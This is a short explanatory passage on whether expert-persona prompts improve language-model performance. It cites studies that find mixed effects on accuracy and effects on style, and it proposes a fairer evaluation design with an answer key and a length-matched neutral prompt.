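In *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert roles usually raised performance or made no significant difference. But irrelevant details in the role description could lower performance by almost 30 points, so adding an elaborate biography may lower performance more than the expert title raises it.

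Role titles do affect tone and style. A title indicates the vocabulary, level of detail and intended reader, so it changes the task as well as the name. Asking for an answer from a paediatric nurse is a reasonable way to get plain advice for parents. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) describe this kind of trade-off between alignment and accuracy in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, where "alignment" includes matters such as style and safe behaviour.

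This difference may explain why the belief persists. An answer in an expert's voice can seem more reliable even when its facts are the same, and a person or model judging the whole answer may score it higher for that voice. A fair test would check the facts against an answer key and rate the style separately. It should also compare "You are an expert physicist" with a neutral sentence of similar length, because any added sentence can change some of the answers.
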